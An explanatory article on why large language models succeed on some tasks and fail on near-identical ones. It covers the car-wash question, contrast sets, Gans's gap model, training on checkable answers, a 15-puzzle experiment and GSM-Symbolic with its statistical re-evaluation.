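# Finding where an AI system's competence ends: tests on neighbouring tasks

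## What it means to find where a system's competence ends

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of writing. As of late 2026, the best of them can prove hard theorems and write working software, yet they still fail at some questions that most people find easy, and sometimes at questions nearly identical to ones they answer correctly. To find where a system starts to fail, researchers change a task slightly and compare the results, check whether a skill carries over to a related task, run automated searches for failures, and try to predict failures from what a task demands. Anyone who wants to give work to a system needs to know where it fails, because a good average result doesn't show which tasks it gets wrong.

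One such failure spread online in February 2026, according to R&D World. A person who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the question began as a post on the social network Mastodon by someone who had tried it on four chatbots and got "walk" from all four. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put it to 53 models through Opper, a company that runs a gateway to many AI models, and 42 chose walking. The reason given was nearly always that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel, which would be sound advice for most errands.

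### The basic terms

An *item* is one question or problem that a tester gives a system, such as the car-wash question in its exact wording. A *task* is a kind of item, such as advising people how to get to a nearby errand. A *neighbouring task* differs from a given task in a small, stated way. For example, advising on errands where the person has to bring the car is a neighbour of advising on errands where only the person has to arrive.

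Testers can alter an item in two ways. A *surface variant* changes the wording, names, numbers or format but keeps the method of solution. The Indian Express reported that when Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told chatbots that his car needed to go to a repair shop 50 metres away, they advised walking there too. A *substantive variant* looks similar but needs a different solution or answer. *The Model Says Walk* (2026), a study of the car-wash question, uses one as its control by replacing the car wash with a coffee shop, which makes walking the correct answer. A system that answers "walk" both times gets the coffee shop right, so testing it on that question alone would not reveal its failure on the car wash.

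The *boundary* of a system's competence is the region of tasks where it goes from mostly succeeding to mostly failing. If a system multiplies four-digit numbers correctly almost every time and eight-digit numbers almost never, its boundary for multiplication lies somewhere in between. In the car wash example, the tasks don't differ in size, and the boundary lies between two errands of the same length.

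A *failure map* records how reliable a system is on each kind of task. For example, it might show that a system is right 98% of the time on errands where only the person has to arrive, and 20% of the time on errands where an object has to come too. An *aggregate score* is the average over all items in a benchmark, a fixed collection of test items. If a benchmark had equal numbers of both errands, this system would score 59%, which doesn't describe its behaviour on either kind. *Transfer* is success on tasks unlike those a system was trained or tested on, because of what it learned from those tasks. It would be transfer if training on car-wash questions also led a system to answer correctly that a broken bicycle must come along to the bicycle shop.

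### Two systems with the same score

An average is often a useful guide to a person's ability, because skill at one thing tends to predict skill at similar things. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that this does not hold for current AI. An invented example shows what an average can hide when it doesn't.

Suppose a benchmark has ten kinds of task, with 100 items of each. One system gets 90 items right on every kind. Another gets all 100 right on nine kinds and none on the tenth. Both get 900 of the 1,000 items right, so both have an overall score of 90%.

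A user whose work never includes the tenth kind should prefer the uneven system, because it gets none of their items wrong, while the even system gets one in ten wrong. More generally, if a share q of someone's work is of the tenth kind, the uneven system succeeds on 1 − q of all their work, while the even system succeeds on 90% whatever q is.

| Share of the user's work that is of the tenth kind | Even system succeeds on | Uneven system succeeds on |
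|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 100% |
| 5% | 90% | 95% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 90% | 50% |

The systems tie only at 10%, the mix that the benchmark's makers happened to choose. The difference grows when a job has many steps. If a job takes ten steps, all from the nine good kinds, and errors are independent, the uneven system always finishes without a mistake, while the even system does so about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power).

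A user who meets the tenth kind can still do well with the uneven system if someone has found out which kind it is, because those items can go to a person and the rest need little checking. Breaking down the scores by kind is useless for the even system, because it scores 90% on every kind and its errors could be anywhere. But a user who does not know what the tenth kind is, and may be about to send the system nothing else, has good reason to choose the even one.

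Whether a system counts as "even" depends on how finely the tester divides the tasks. The ten errors in each kind of task may occur at random, or they may occur on the same ten items every time, with something in common that nobody has noticed. In that second case, a finer division would show that the system is uneven and make it more useful.

Real systems are far less clean than this, but their errors do cluster. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Of the remaining wrong answers across the benchmark, 73% were on visual perception. Users should therefore expect fewer errors than the average suggests when they send a model only text, and more when they send it pictures.

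Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a profile that compares each of a model's abilities with people's. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score, divide by the human standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores spread), and cap extreme values. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above human experts on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below the human average on a set of visual puzzles. The mean of the two, about 0.49, would suggest a model moderately better than people at everything. Morris and colleagues also offer a single index of unevenness, the standard deviation of these values, which here is 1.50. The index shows how uneven a model is but not which tasks it is weak at, so choosing what to delegate requires the profile.

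### What makes a variant fair

A failure on a neighbouring task is evidence about the system only if the test is sound. The variant must have a correct answer, people must be able to solve it, and it must differ from the original task only in the stated way.

The car-wash question meets these conditions less well than its fame suggests. R&D World notes an objection from IBM's magazine that the episode has as much to do with ambiguity about the user's intent as with reasoning. And when Wunderlich had the polling firm Rapidata put the same forced choice to 10,000 people, 71.5% correctly chose driving. More than a quarter made the "machine" mistake, perhaps because they clicked in a hurry. OpenAI's GPT-5 did about as well as the people polled, answering correctly in seven runs out of ten.

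Later test-makers wrote stricter rules for choosing items. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) accept an item only if common knowledge is enough to see that the request cannot work and the item contains no harmless side question that a system could answer while ignoring the obstacle. Without the second rule, a reply could be correct and still miss what the item was meant to test.

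The best way to check that people can solve the variant is to test them before and after the change. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small edits to test items from ten language datasets, usually changing the correct answer. They then took part of the test themselves, with nobody answering items they had made. When they judged whether film reviews were positive, their accuracy went from 94.3% to 93.9%, while the model's fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. Those edits clearly hurt only the model. On a dataset about which person or thing a phrase refers to, the researchers lost 6.8 points and the model 15.1, so some of the model's loss may reflect harder items. The researchers were also specialists, and the general public might have lost more.

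Keeping everything else fixed is the hardest condition to meet. Gardner and colleagues kept their edits small to preserve the original's habits of phrasing. For example, they changed "twice as many dogs" to "three times as many" in a sentence comparing two pictures. Yet on DROP, a dataset of questions about numbers and events in a passage, some of their edits added a step of reasoning, which arguably makes a question harder as well as different. The model's score on DROP fell from 79.9 to 54.2. The researchers had labelled each edit by type, and the model did better on questions with added steps (67.5) than on those with a changed order of events (47.3), so longer reasoning is not the main explanation for the drop.

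How testers choose their items also affects what a failure rate means. Gardner and colleagues wrote theirs without consulting a model's answers. Wu and colleagues kept items that a strong model had failed, and Kelly and colleagues accepted a starting question only if at least one of five models failed it. Selecting items that models fail is a good way to find weak spots, but it makes the failure rate a poor estimate of how often users will run into them, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge about their own benchmark.

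If a variant is fair, a wrong answer shows that the system's competence does not cover that item. But even a full set of right answers on perfectly fair variants cannot show that it covers the whole neighbourhood, because nobody can write out every similar item.

### Missing ability and unreliable ability

A system can give a wrong answer because it lacks an ability or because it has the ability but does not use it every time. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity is used on a given occasion. A single test result, whether a pass or a failure, does not settle whether the system has the capacity.

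Repetition is the simplest way to begin separating the two. Wunderlich asked each of the 53 models the car-wash question ten times:

- 5 models were right every time.
- 15 were right on some runs and wrong on others.
- 33 were never right.

The models in the middle group can evidently produce the correct answer, but not reliably. Single runs had misclassified several of them. GLM-4.7, for example, failed the single test and then answered correctly in six of ten repeat runs. A correct answer can also mislead. Perplexity's Sonar passed the single test by arguing that driving pollutes less than walking, because walking burns calories and food takes energy to produce. In the repeat test it gave the same argument but concluded "walk" all ten times.

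The 33 models' consistent failure does not prove that they lack the ability. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failure on a test always means a missing competence. Some other demand of the test, such as the required answer format, may cause the failure. Wu and colleagues checked for this by re-questioning four models in cases where the model had noticed the obstacle but gone along with the request anyway. When asked about the relevant fact alone, without the distracting task, the models answered correctly in over 90% of those cases. Wu and colleagues call the problem one of elicitation, not competence. Their evidence supports this for the cases they re-asked, but it is weaker for the many replies that showed no awareness of the obstacle.

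*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) similarly divides the field's findings into decisive failures and performance that looks adequate but is unstable. Among the strongest current models, instability seems to account for most of the remaining errors on elementary questions. The top five models in the study by Kelly and colleagues reached 100% when one success in several tries was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Both kinds of failure give a wrong answer to a user who asks once, but they need different remedies, because a clearer prompt or a second attempt can only help if the model already has the ability.

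### Where the ideas and the words come from

The method is older than chatbots. Linguists have long used minimal pairs, two words such as "bat" and "pat" that differ in one sound and in meaning, to show which sounds matter in a language. Around 2020, researchers in language processing turned the idea into a general way of testing software. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) borrowed a practice from software engineering, checking a program's behaviour without looking inside it. Its method, CheckList, includes invariance tests, where an edit should not change the output, and directional tests, where an edit should change the output in a known direction. Users enter the results in a grid of abilities against types of test, an early failure map. One commercial program that judged whether a text was positive or negative failed 0% of simple items testing names of people and places,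 15% of those testing vocabulary and 76.4% of those testing negation.

Gardner and colleagues gave a more formal account the same year. For an item x and a measure d of how far apart two items are, the *local decision boundary* around x is the set of all items x′ with d(x, x′) < ε, for some small ε, together with their correct answers. A *contrast set* is a sample from this set, usually of items whose answer differs from that of x, and a model is consistent on it only if it gets every item right. No formula for d works well on sentences, so the researchers relied on expert judgement of what counts as close. Their boundary between correct answers is different from the boundary of competence, which separates a system's successes from its failures. The two are connected because a system errs wherever it draws the line between answers in the wrong place, and items near the correct line are useful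 for finding those errors.

The now popular word "jagged" has a different origin. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a working paper of September 2023 by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, used it in reporting an experiment with consultants. *Organization Science* published the paper in March 2026 (Harvard Business School, 2026). O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note on word history for the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces "jagged intelligence" to a July 2024 post by Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI. Karpathy's example was a leading model that got wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger. He also wrote of the successes and failures that "it's not always obvious which is which."

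These writers mean slightly different things. Dell'Acqua and colleagues contrast tasks that seem equally difficult, Karpathy contrasts very hard problems with very easy ones, and the essay in The Yale Review describes failures on problems similar to those a system solves. A model that is good at competition mathematics and bad at reading clocks is jagged in Karpathy's sense, even if no one has compared its performance on two neighbouring tasks.

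## Theories of why competence is uneven across similar tasks

Calling a system jagged describes its failures without explaining them. One explanation is that the system has gaps in what it has learned. The economist Joshua Gans (2026) expresses this idea mathematically in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* and works out what it means for users. Other writers ask where the gaps come from, and two of them trained small networks on artificial tasks to watch uneven competence develop.

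### Known answers with guesses in between

Gans places all tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task has one correct answer, which is a number that drifts at random along the line. For two tasks a distance D apart, the difference between their answers follows a normal distribution with variance D. The answer to another task is therefore a good guide to the one the user wants only if that task is nearby.

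The system knows the correct answers at certain points, which lie scattered at random with an average of λ per unit of length. For a task x between two neighbouring known points a and b, the best guess lies on the straight line that joins the two known answers. The *error variance*, meaning the average squared error of that guess, is

v(x) = (x − a)(b − x)/(b − a).

The error variance is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two adjacent known points, where it equals a quarter of the distance between them. If the known points are at 0 and 8, the variance is 7/8 for the task at 1 and 2 for the task at 4.

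In a gap of length L, the error variance at distance d from the left end is v = d(L − d)/L. If d is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to L, its average is L/2 and the average of d² is L²/3. The average error variance is then (L²/2 − L²/3)/L = L/6, which is proportional to the length of the gap.

### Why users meet the long gaps more often

Gans illustrates the next step with a bridge whose pylons are the known points. Its spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, and the long spans sag more. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge walks 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If the walker can accept an average of at most 6 metres, the engineer would wrongly conclude that the bridge is safe enough.

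Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It is stronger when the points lie at random. The nearest known point on each side of any task is 1/λ away on average, so the gap around the task averages 2/λ, twice the average gap on the line. Dividing by 6 gives an average error variance of 1/(3λ) for the tasks that users bring.

Suppose using the system on task x is worth 1 − v(x)/q to a user, and doing without it is worth 0. Here q is the largest error variance at which the system is still worth using, so it is high where mistakes do little harm and low where they do a lot. A user who can't see where the known points are has to accept or refuse the system for all tasks at once. Accepting is worthwhile if the average error variance, 1/(3λ), is no more than q.

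The walker's limit of 6 metres corresponds to q = 1. Crossing without a map of the pylons is then worth 1 − 6.8/6, a loss of about 0.13 per task. With a map, the walker could use all of the short spans and the first and last 1.2 metres of each long one. By Gans's formulas, the map turns the loss into a gain of about 0.24 per task, with no change to the system.

### Denser coverage and slow learning

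Doubling the number of pylons in the same pattern shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The average span the walker meets falls from 6.8 to 3.4 metres, and the error variance also halves. But 80% of the walk is still on the longer spans, and the average span the walker meets is still 1.36 times the plain average. For randomly scattered points this ratio is 2 at any density, because new points land in gaps only in proportion to their length. Gans uses this to explain why systems with much better benchmark scores still produce surprising failures.

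The argument shows only that unevenness persists relative to the average. A user with q = 1 can now cross the whole bridge, because the error variance is at most 1, even in the middle of a 4-metre span. When the points are random, some long gaps always remain, but a user with a fixed tolerance encounters them less and less often.

A developer can also put new points where they help most. If a bridge has spans of 2 and 8 metres, adding a pylon in the middle of the long span leaves spans of 2, 4 and 4 metres, and the walker's average drops to 3.6 metres. Adding it in the middle of the short span leaves spans of 1, 1 and 8 metres, and the walker's average is 6.6 metres. The engineer's plain average is 3.3 metres either way, so a developer whose benchmark has one question per gap has no incentive to choose the better place.

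Users could try to map the system's reliability themselves. Gans models a user who keeps testing the system wherever they are least sure of it, and who assumes that similar tasks have similar reliability. The model gives an upper limit on the uncertainty that remains after a given number of tests. This limit falls more slowly when tasks can differ in more independent ways, such as topic, length and format. Under one standard assumption about how irregularly reliability varies across tasks, halving the limit takes about 4 times as many tests if tasks differ in one way, and about 1,000 times as many if they differ in nine.

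Gans calls this a speed limit on learning. A ceiling on the remaining uncertainty shows only that users might learn slowly, but counting the combinations they would have to test supports the conclusion. If each kind of difference is divided into ten steps, one kind gives 10 combinations and nine kinds give a billion. Users who avoid tasks they don't trust the system to do may also never notice when a new version has become good at them.

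### How well the model fits real tasks

The difference between 5 and 6.8 metres comes from counting spans in one case and metres in the other. A benchmark repeats the engineer's mistake only if it gives every gap equal weight. GLUE, an early collection of language tests, does something similar by weighting its tasks roughly equally. Gans acknowledges that Chatbot Arena, where the public writes the prompts and votes on the replies, is closer to the walker's view. If a benchmark samples tasks exactly as users do, there is no discrepancy.

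Users can also do better than a benchmark suggests. Kelly and colleagues started from questions that some model had already failed, so their items are probably harder for models than a typical user's. People may also mostly ask about things that many others have written about, where a system's coverage is likely to be dense. Gans assumes instead that tasks arrive evenly along the line, regardless of where the known points are. Determining whether users do better or worse than a benchmark suggests therefore requires data, and Gans does not fit the model to data from any system.

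Real tasks also vary along more than one dimension. In that case, Gans replaces each gap with the region of tasks closer to one known point than to any other. A random task is still more likely to fall in a large region than a small one, so users encounter the sparse regions too often. How much this adds to their errors depends on the shape of the regions and on how answers vary across them, so the factor of 2 may not hold.

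A more serious difficulty is that Gans set out to explain uneven performance on near-identical tasks, but Gans's model implies that a system must be almost equally reliable on them. In the formula for v(x), moving a small distance along the line changes the error variance by at most that distance, so the model produces good and bad stretches but no sudden drop between them. It can explain the car-wash and coffee-shop questions only if they are far apart for the system, even though they look alike to people. Gans suggests that distance could come from an embedding, a numerical representation of text, but does not test whether any embedding puts such pairs far apart.

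### Training on answers that a program can check

Gans scatters the known points at random, while Andrej Karpathy thinks a system's strengths follow from how companies train it. Karpathy (2025) recounts in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards became a major new stage of training in 2025. In this stage, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

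Karpathy's *Verifiability* says that this kind of practice requires a model to be able to start afresh, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic score for each one. Mathematics and programming meet all three requirements. Creative work, strategy and tasks that mix context with common sense mostly do not, so progress on them depends on imitating examples or on whatever carries over from other training. Karpathy also notes that benchmarks nearly always have checkable answers. Companies can therefore train models on tasks close to those in a benchmark, which raises their scores on it without necessarily helping on tasks that are a little less similar.

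The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that Karpathy contrasts the silly mistakes of ChatGPT's free voice mode with the ability of a paid programming agent to restructure a large body of code in an hour. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems because the two are different products, and Karpathy suspects that OpenAI has neglected the voice mode. A fair test would compare checkable and uncheckable tasks within a single model.

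Checkability also cannot fully explain the unevenness, because many well-known failures have answers that are trivial to check, such as whether 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, or what a picture shows in many cases. Karpathy has since added a second factor, how much companies emphasised the task in training, according to a summary of a 2026 interview that MarketNews reposted. This can explain failures on easily checked tasks, but outsiders rarely know what a company trained its model on, so they can attribute almost any failure to a lack of emphasis.

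Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, try to make such emphasis measurable. Training consists of many small adjustments to a model's internal numbers, and Shu and Wei define each ability's share of the total adjustment. If the total is fixed, a larger share for one ability leaves less for the others, unless the abilities overlap enough for practice at one to improve another. They prove that a lasting concentration of these shares produces uneven gains. The proof assumes that an ability's growth roughly tracks its share, and a sceptic would mostly question this assumption. More usefully, they predict that shares measured early in training should forecast later unevenness better than the model's size does. Their work is theoretical, and they leave testing this prediction to others.

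### A puzzle solver that fails on solved puzzles

A model's competence can be uneven even within a single task whose answers can all be checked. Aatish Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order on a four-by-four grid. Bhatia wrote each game as a string of symbols: 16 for the starting board, one for each tile moved, and a full stop when the puzzle is solved. A conventional algorithm solved a million random boards, and the model learned to predict the next symbol in those solutions.

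The model made exactly the same moves as the algorithm on 2,996 of 3,000 new random boards. It solved two of the remaining four by a different route and failed on the other two. Memorised answers can't explain this, since the puzzle has over ten trillion possible boards and the training set contained about one in ten million of them.

Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from the solution. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. The model gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so its confidence did not indicate that they were wrong.

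Accuracy was nearly perfect on the scrambled boards that were common in training and fell sharply on easier ones, the opposite of how people learn the game. The starting boards caused this. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training set probably contained no boards this easy. Easy boards were therefore out of distribution, meaning they came from a different kind of source than the training data.

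Yet every solution in the training data passes through a board one move from the end. The model handled such boards almost every time at the end of a long game, but failed when a game started from one. Its competence therefore depended on how it reached a position as well as on the position itself, which a tester who looked only at the difficulty of the boards would miss.

The puzzle also shows that a user's chance of seeing the failure depends heavily on how they choose boards. Someone who begins with an easy example, as people often do, would see it at once, while someone who draws boards at random would almost never see it. Bhatia estimates that, at one board a second, it would take eight thousand years of random draws to come across one of the boards that defeated the model.

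### A network that learns only part of what a task needs

Missing training examples do not explain every local failure. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Ioannis Tsiokos (2026) built a two-layer task to see what a network learns about the lower layer when it trains only on the upper one. Each board has five slots, and each of four records adds a weight to one slot. The lower-layer task is to add up the weights in each slot.

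The upper layer uses only the first slot's total, measured in twelfths. A total of 12 or less makes the board low, 24 or more makes it high, and anything in between is neutral. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it alone. While the switch is off, the next board is low with probability 1/2 and high with probability 1/4. While it is on, those two probabilities swap. The network receives the records and must output probabilities for the next board, so it has to track the switch across many boards.

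Tsiokos trained three small networks on these odds without showing them the totals. A probe, a simple classifier fitted to a network's internal activity, could read the first slot's total correctly on 97% to 98% of boards. For the four slots that the prediction never uses, it was correct on 5% to 10% of boards, down from 24% to 37% before training. A more flexible probe still read those totals correctly about 38% of the time, so the networks had not lost the information completely. In a version of the task that needed all five totals, the simple probe could read all five.

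The networks' average error was at most 0.0003 bits, against 0.0135 for a predictor that ignores earlier boards. But Tsiokos also built histories in which one high or low board comes before a run of up to eight neutral ones. On the worst of these, the networks misplaced about a quarter of the probability. That is the whole difference between the two sets of odds, so the error was as large as if the networks had the switch in the wrong position.

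Other failures clustered at the cutoffs. Tsiokos checked three further networks on all 24,435 possible sets of totals. Together, the networks treated a board as the wrong category 473 times, and in 433 of those cases the first slot's total was within a twelfth of 12 or 24. Fewer than 4% of boards are that close to a cutoff.

Further experiments changed one thing at a time:

- Some networks also learned to output the totals, but this output did not feed into their predictions. They misread 331, 725 and 637 boards. When Tsiokos connected the output to the prediction, the numbers fell to 117, 43 and 39.
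- Networks that received the exact totals misread 0, 0 and 2 boards when each possible total had its own input, and 317, 121 and 10 when the totals arrived as ordinary numbers.
- A network that computed all the totals perfectly lost much of this ability after a single training step on the prediction. Of 1,555 test sequences, it still got 393, 5 and 518 right in the three runs. When Tsiokos stopped the prediction training from altering that part of the network, all 1,555 stayed correct.

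Tsiokos concludes that gaps in coverage cannot be the full explanation, because the networks in each comparison had the same training data. Adding more boards at the cutoffs also did not reliably fix the misreads. These results are good evidence against a theory in which failures depend only on the examples a system has seen. They are weaker evidence against Gans's model, because its known points can stand for anything that makes a system reliable nearby, including a better internal connection. That flexibility makes the model hard to refute, but it also means the model cannot be used to predict which points a given system will lack. The experiment covers only one artificial task and networks with about 40,000 adjustable numbers, and some failures remained even with exact totals.

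### Where each account places the failures

The accounts send a tester to different places, and different results would count against them.

| Account | Where failures should lie | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps between known points (Gans) | Far from anything the system has learned, with error growing gradually | Sharp failures close to known points, on a good measure of distance |
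| Checkable answers (Karpathy) | In work that no program can score, and in checkable tasks that companies did not emphasise | Equal progress on both kinds of work after equal training effort |
| Rare inputs (Bhatia) | On inputs that seldom occur in training, however easy they are | Failures that persist after training on many such inputs |
| Partly learned quantities (Tsiokos) | Near values where a rule changes its answer, and on tasks that need a quantity the training task did not | Errors spread evenly over all values |

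The car-wash question fits more than one row. Texts that recommend driving 50 metres are presumably rare, so a model that follows familiar patterns would tend to recommend walking. But Wu and colleagues found that models that noticed an obstacle and ignored it could usually state the relevant fact when asked about it alone. This resembles the networks whose totals did not affect their predictions. The two explanations suggest different experiments. If rarity is the cause, training on more errands that involve bringing an object should help. If the model has the fact but does not use it, asking for the fact first should help without further training.

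## Experiments that repeat a problem or change only its surface

The simplest way to look for failures near a task that a system can do is to repeat the question or change only its surface, so that the same method still solves it. A system that has learned the method and applies it reliably should keep answering correctly. School mathematics suits these tests because a program can write new versions of a problem and work out the right answers.

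### Turning one problem into many

A *template* is a problem with blanks for names and numbers, along with rules for filling the blanks and a formula for the answer. Suppose Olivia has 23 dollars, buys five bagels at 3 dollars each, and wants to know how much money she has left. A template for this problem might be:

- Text: [name] has m dollars and buys n [food] at p dollars each. How much money does [name] have left?
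- Rules: m is a whole number from 20 to 50, n is from 2 to 6, p is from 2 to 4, and np is at most m, so that nobody spends more than they have.
- Answer: m − np.

The original problem has m = 23, n = 5 and p = 3, so the answer is 8. In another version, Tomás has 41 dollars and buys 6 muffins at 4 dollars each, and the answer is 17. The rules allow 461 sets of numbers, so with ten names and five foods, the template produces 23,050 problems. A problem that involves division needs another rule to keep the answer a whole number.

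These are all surface variants, since the solver always multiplies and then subtracts, but some are harder than others. A solver is more likely to make a mistake on 41 − 6 × 4 than on 20 − 2 × 2, and this difference became important in the dispute over the best-known experiment of this kind.

### The GSM-Symbolic experiment

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made templates from 100 test problems in GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only the four basic arithmetic operations. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 test sets, each with one variant of every problem. To catch mistakes, they checked that every template gave the original answer when filled with the original numbers, read ten variants of each template, and rechecked any question that fewer than two models got right.

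They tested 25 models, including four from OpenAI, among them GPT-4o and o1-preview. The rest were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and all were small by the standards of the time. Each prompt contained eight solved problems before the question, including one about Olivia's bagels.

Google's Gemma2-9B scored over 12 points higher on its best test set than on its worst, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini about 15 points higher. Chance alone would produce a spread of this size in any model with a moderate error rate. If a model had an independent 80% chance of solving each question, its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 questions would typically differ by about 18 points. The spread does show that the models solved some variants of a template and missed others, because a model that either always or never solved each template would get the same score on every set.

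Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the variants. The gap was negligible for GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 8B, and larger for several others. Changing only the names had less effect than changing only the numbers. One explanation is *contamination*, meaning that some of the test problems were in the models' training data, so the models did better on them than on new problems of the same kind.

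In a separate test, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. In the bagel problem, such a clause might mention that two of the bagels were smaller, which could lead a solver to subtract two. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and the models still did poorly when the prompt included several solved examples with similar distractions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models of the time were imitating reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

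### Why 5,000 variants are fewer than they seem

A set of 5,000 variants sounds like plenty of evidence. But a model that solves one variant of the bagel problem will probably solve the next one too, so a tester learns less from the second answer than from an answer to a new problem. Let ρ be the correlation between a model's results on two variants of the same template. For estimating average accuracy, N variants in groups of m are then worth about

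N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent problems. With 5,000 variants in groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 196 problems. A statistical test that treated all 5,000 answers as independent would be far too confident.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, therefore tested 20 of the open-weight models again and fitted a *mixed-effects model* to the results of each one. It works with the odds of a correct answer, which are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. For a question from template t, the equation is

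log(odds of a correct answer) = a + u_t + bV,

where V is 0 for the original question and 1 for a variant. The number a sets the language model's general level, and u_t moves it up or down for template t, because some problems are easier than others. The number b is the same for every template and measures the effect of being a variant. The word "mixed" refers to the combination of this fixed effect with effects that differ at random from template to template. If being a variant halves the odds, a problem that the language model solves 90% of the time falls to 82%, and one that it solves 50% of the time falls to 33%.

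To see whether b could be zero, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 templates at random from the 100, allowing repeats, and fitted the equation again. They did this 2,000 times, always keeping a template's original and its variants together. They counted an effect as statistically significant if b had the same sign in more than 97.5% of the fits.

By this standard, 8 of the 20 models performed significantly differently on the variants. If the variants made no difference to any model, about one in 20 would still show a significant difference by chance, so eight is more than chance would usually produce. But the other 12 showed no significant difference, whereas readers of the 2024 results might expect every model to do worse.

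A model's score may really have dropped even if the difference was not statistically significant. There were only 100 original problems, so a score of 80% has a standard error of about 4 points. Comparing variants with their own originals removes some of this noise, but a real drop of 2 or 3 points could easily go undetected, and making more variants would not help. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the originals, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because all 25 answered the same 100 questions. If those questions happened to be a little easier than their variants, every model would tend to do better on them.

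### Larger numbers and different prompts

The originals do seem to have been easier in one respect, because Długosz and colleagues found that whole numbers tend to be larger in the variants, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. To measure the effect, Długosz and colleagues scored each question for how many digits it contains by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as numerals. For a version of the bagel problem with the numerals 23, 5 and 3, the score is 1.36 + 0.70 + 0.48 = 2.54. Multiplying any one of these numbers by ten adds 1 to the score.

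They then added this score to the equation as a second fixed effect. Larger numbers went with lower accuracy in four of the eight models. After this adjustment for number size, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant in four models, though not exactly the same four.

Długosz and colleagues also gave the eight models the same questions with four other prompts. Two of these reworded the solved examples in ordinary prose, and one of the two had separate headings for the known quantities and the quantity to find. The other two asked the model to write a short Python program, which a computer then ran. For five of the eight models, the difference between originals and variants was not significant under any of the four prompts.

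The remaining three models behaved differently from one another. Microsoft's phi-2 did worse on variants when it answered in prose, but not when it wrote programs, which suggests its trouble was with the arithmetic. Google's gemma-2b did worse on variants with the plain prose prompt but not with the headings, perhaps because the headings helped it keep track of which number belonged to which object. Phi-3.5-mini showed a barely significant effect with one of the programming prompts.

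An effect can disappear under a new prompt without the model coping any better. If a model does badly on both originals and variants, there is little room for a difference between them. Llama 3 8B became much less accurate with the prose prompts and often gave no answer at all. Długosz and colleagues also acknowledge that their prompts changed too many things at once to separate reliance on familiar patterns from general sensitivity to format.

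They argue that arithmetic slips should not count as failures of reasoning. This is a good objection to Mirzadeh and colleagues' conclusion, but it matters less to someone who wants a correct invoice. If the model becomes unreliable when prices have four digits, its competence ends there for that person, whatever the cause, and the useful response is to have it write a program to do the arithmetic.

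The re-evaluation did not include OpenAI's models or the irrelevant-clause test, so the drops of up to 65% remain a result about models from 2024. Neither study covers the models people use at the end of 2026.

### Later tests on the same kind of problem

Two other studies from 2026 fill part of this gap. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) made 4,473 new tests from the same 100 problems, using changes including paraphrases, spelling mistakes, layout changes and irrelevant sentences. Each kind of change had up to five levels of severity. For each kind, Golsefid recorded the lowest level at which a model's accuracy fell below 80% of its accuracy on the unchanged problems.

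The stronger models of the four handled changes to wording and layout well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also handled added context well, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell below the 80% line on some of it. This suggests that irrelevant information had stopped being a problem for some models by 2025, though Golsefid's added sentences differed from the misleading clauses used in 2024. All four models fell below the line when Golsefid added instructions that conflicted with the task. This is less clearly a failure on a surface variant, because some users may want a model to follow the later instruction.

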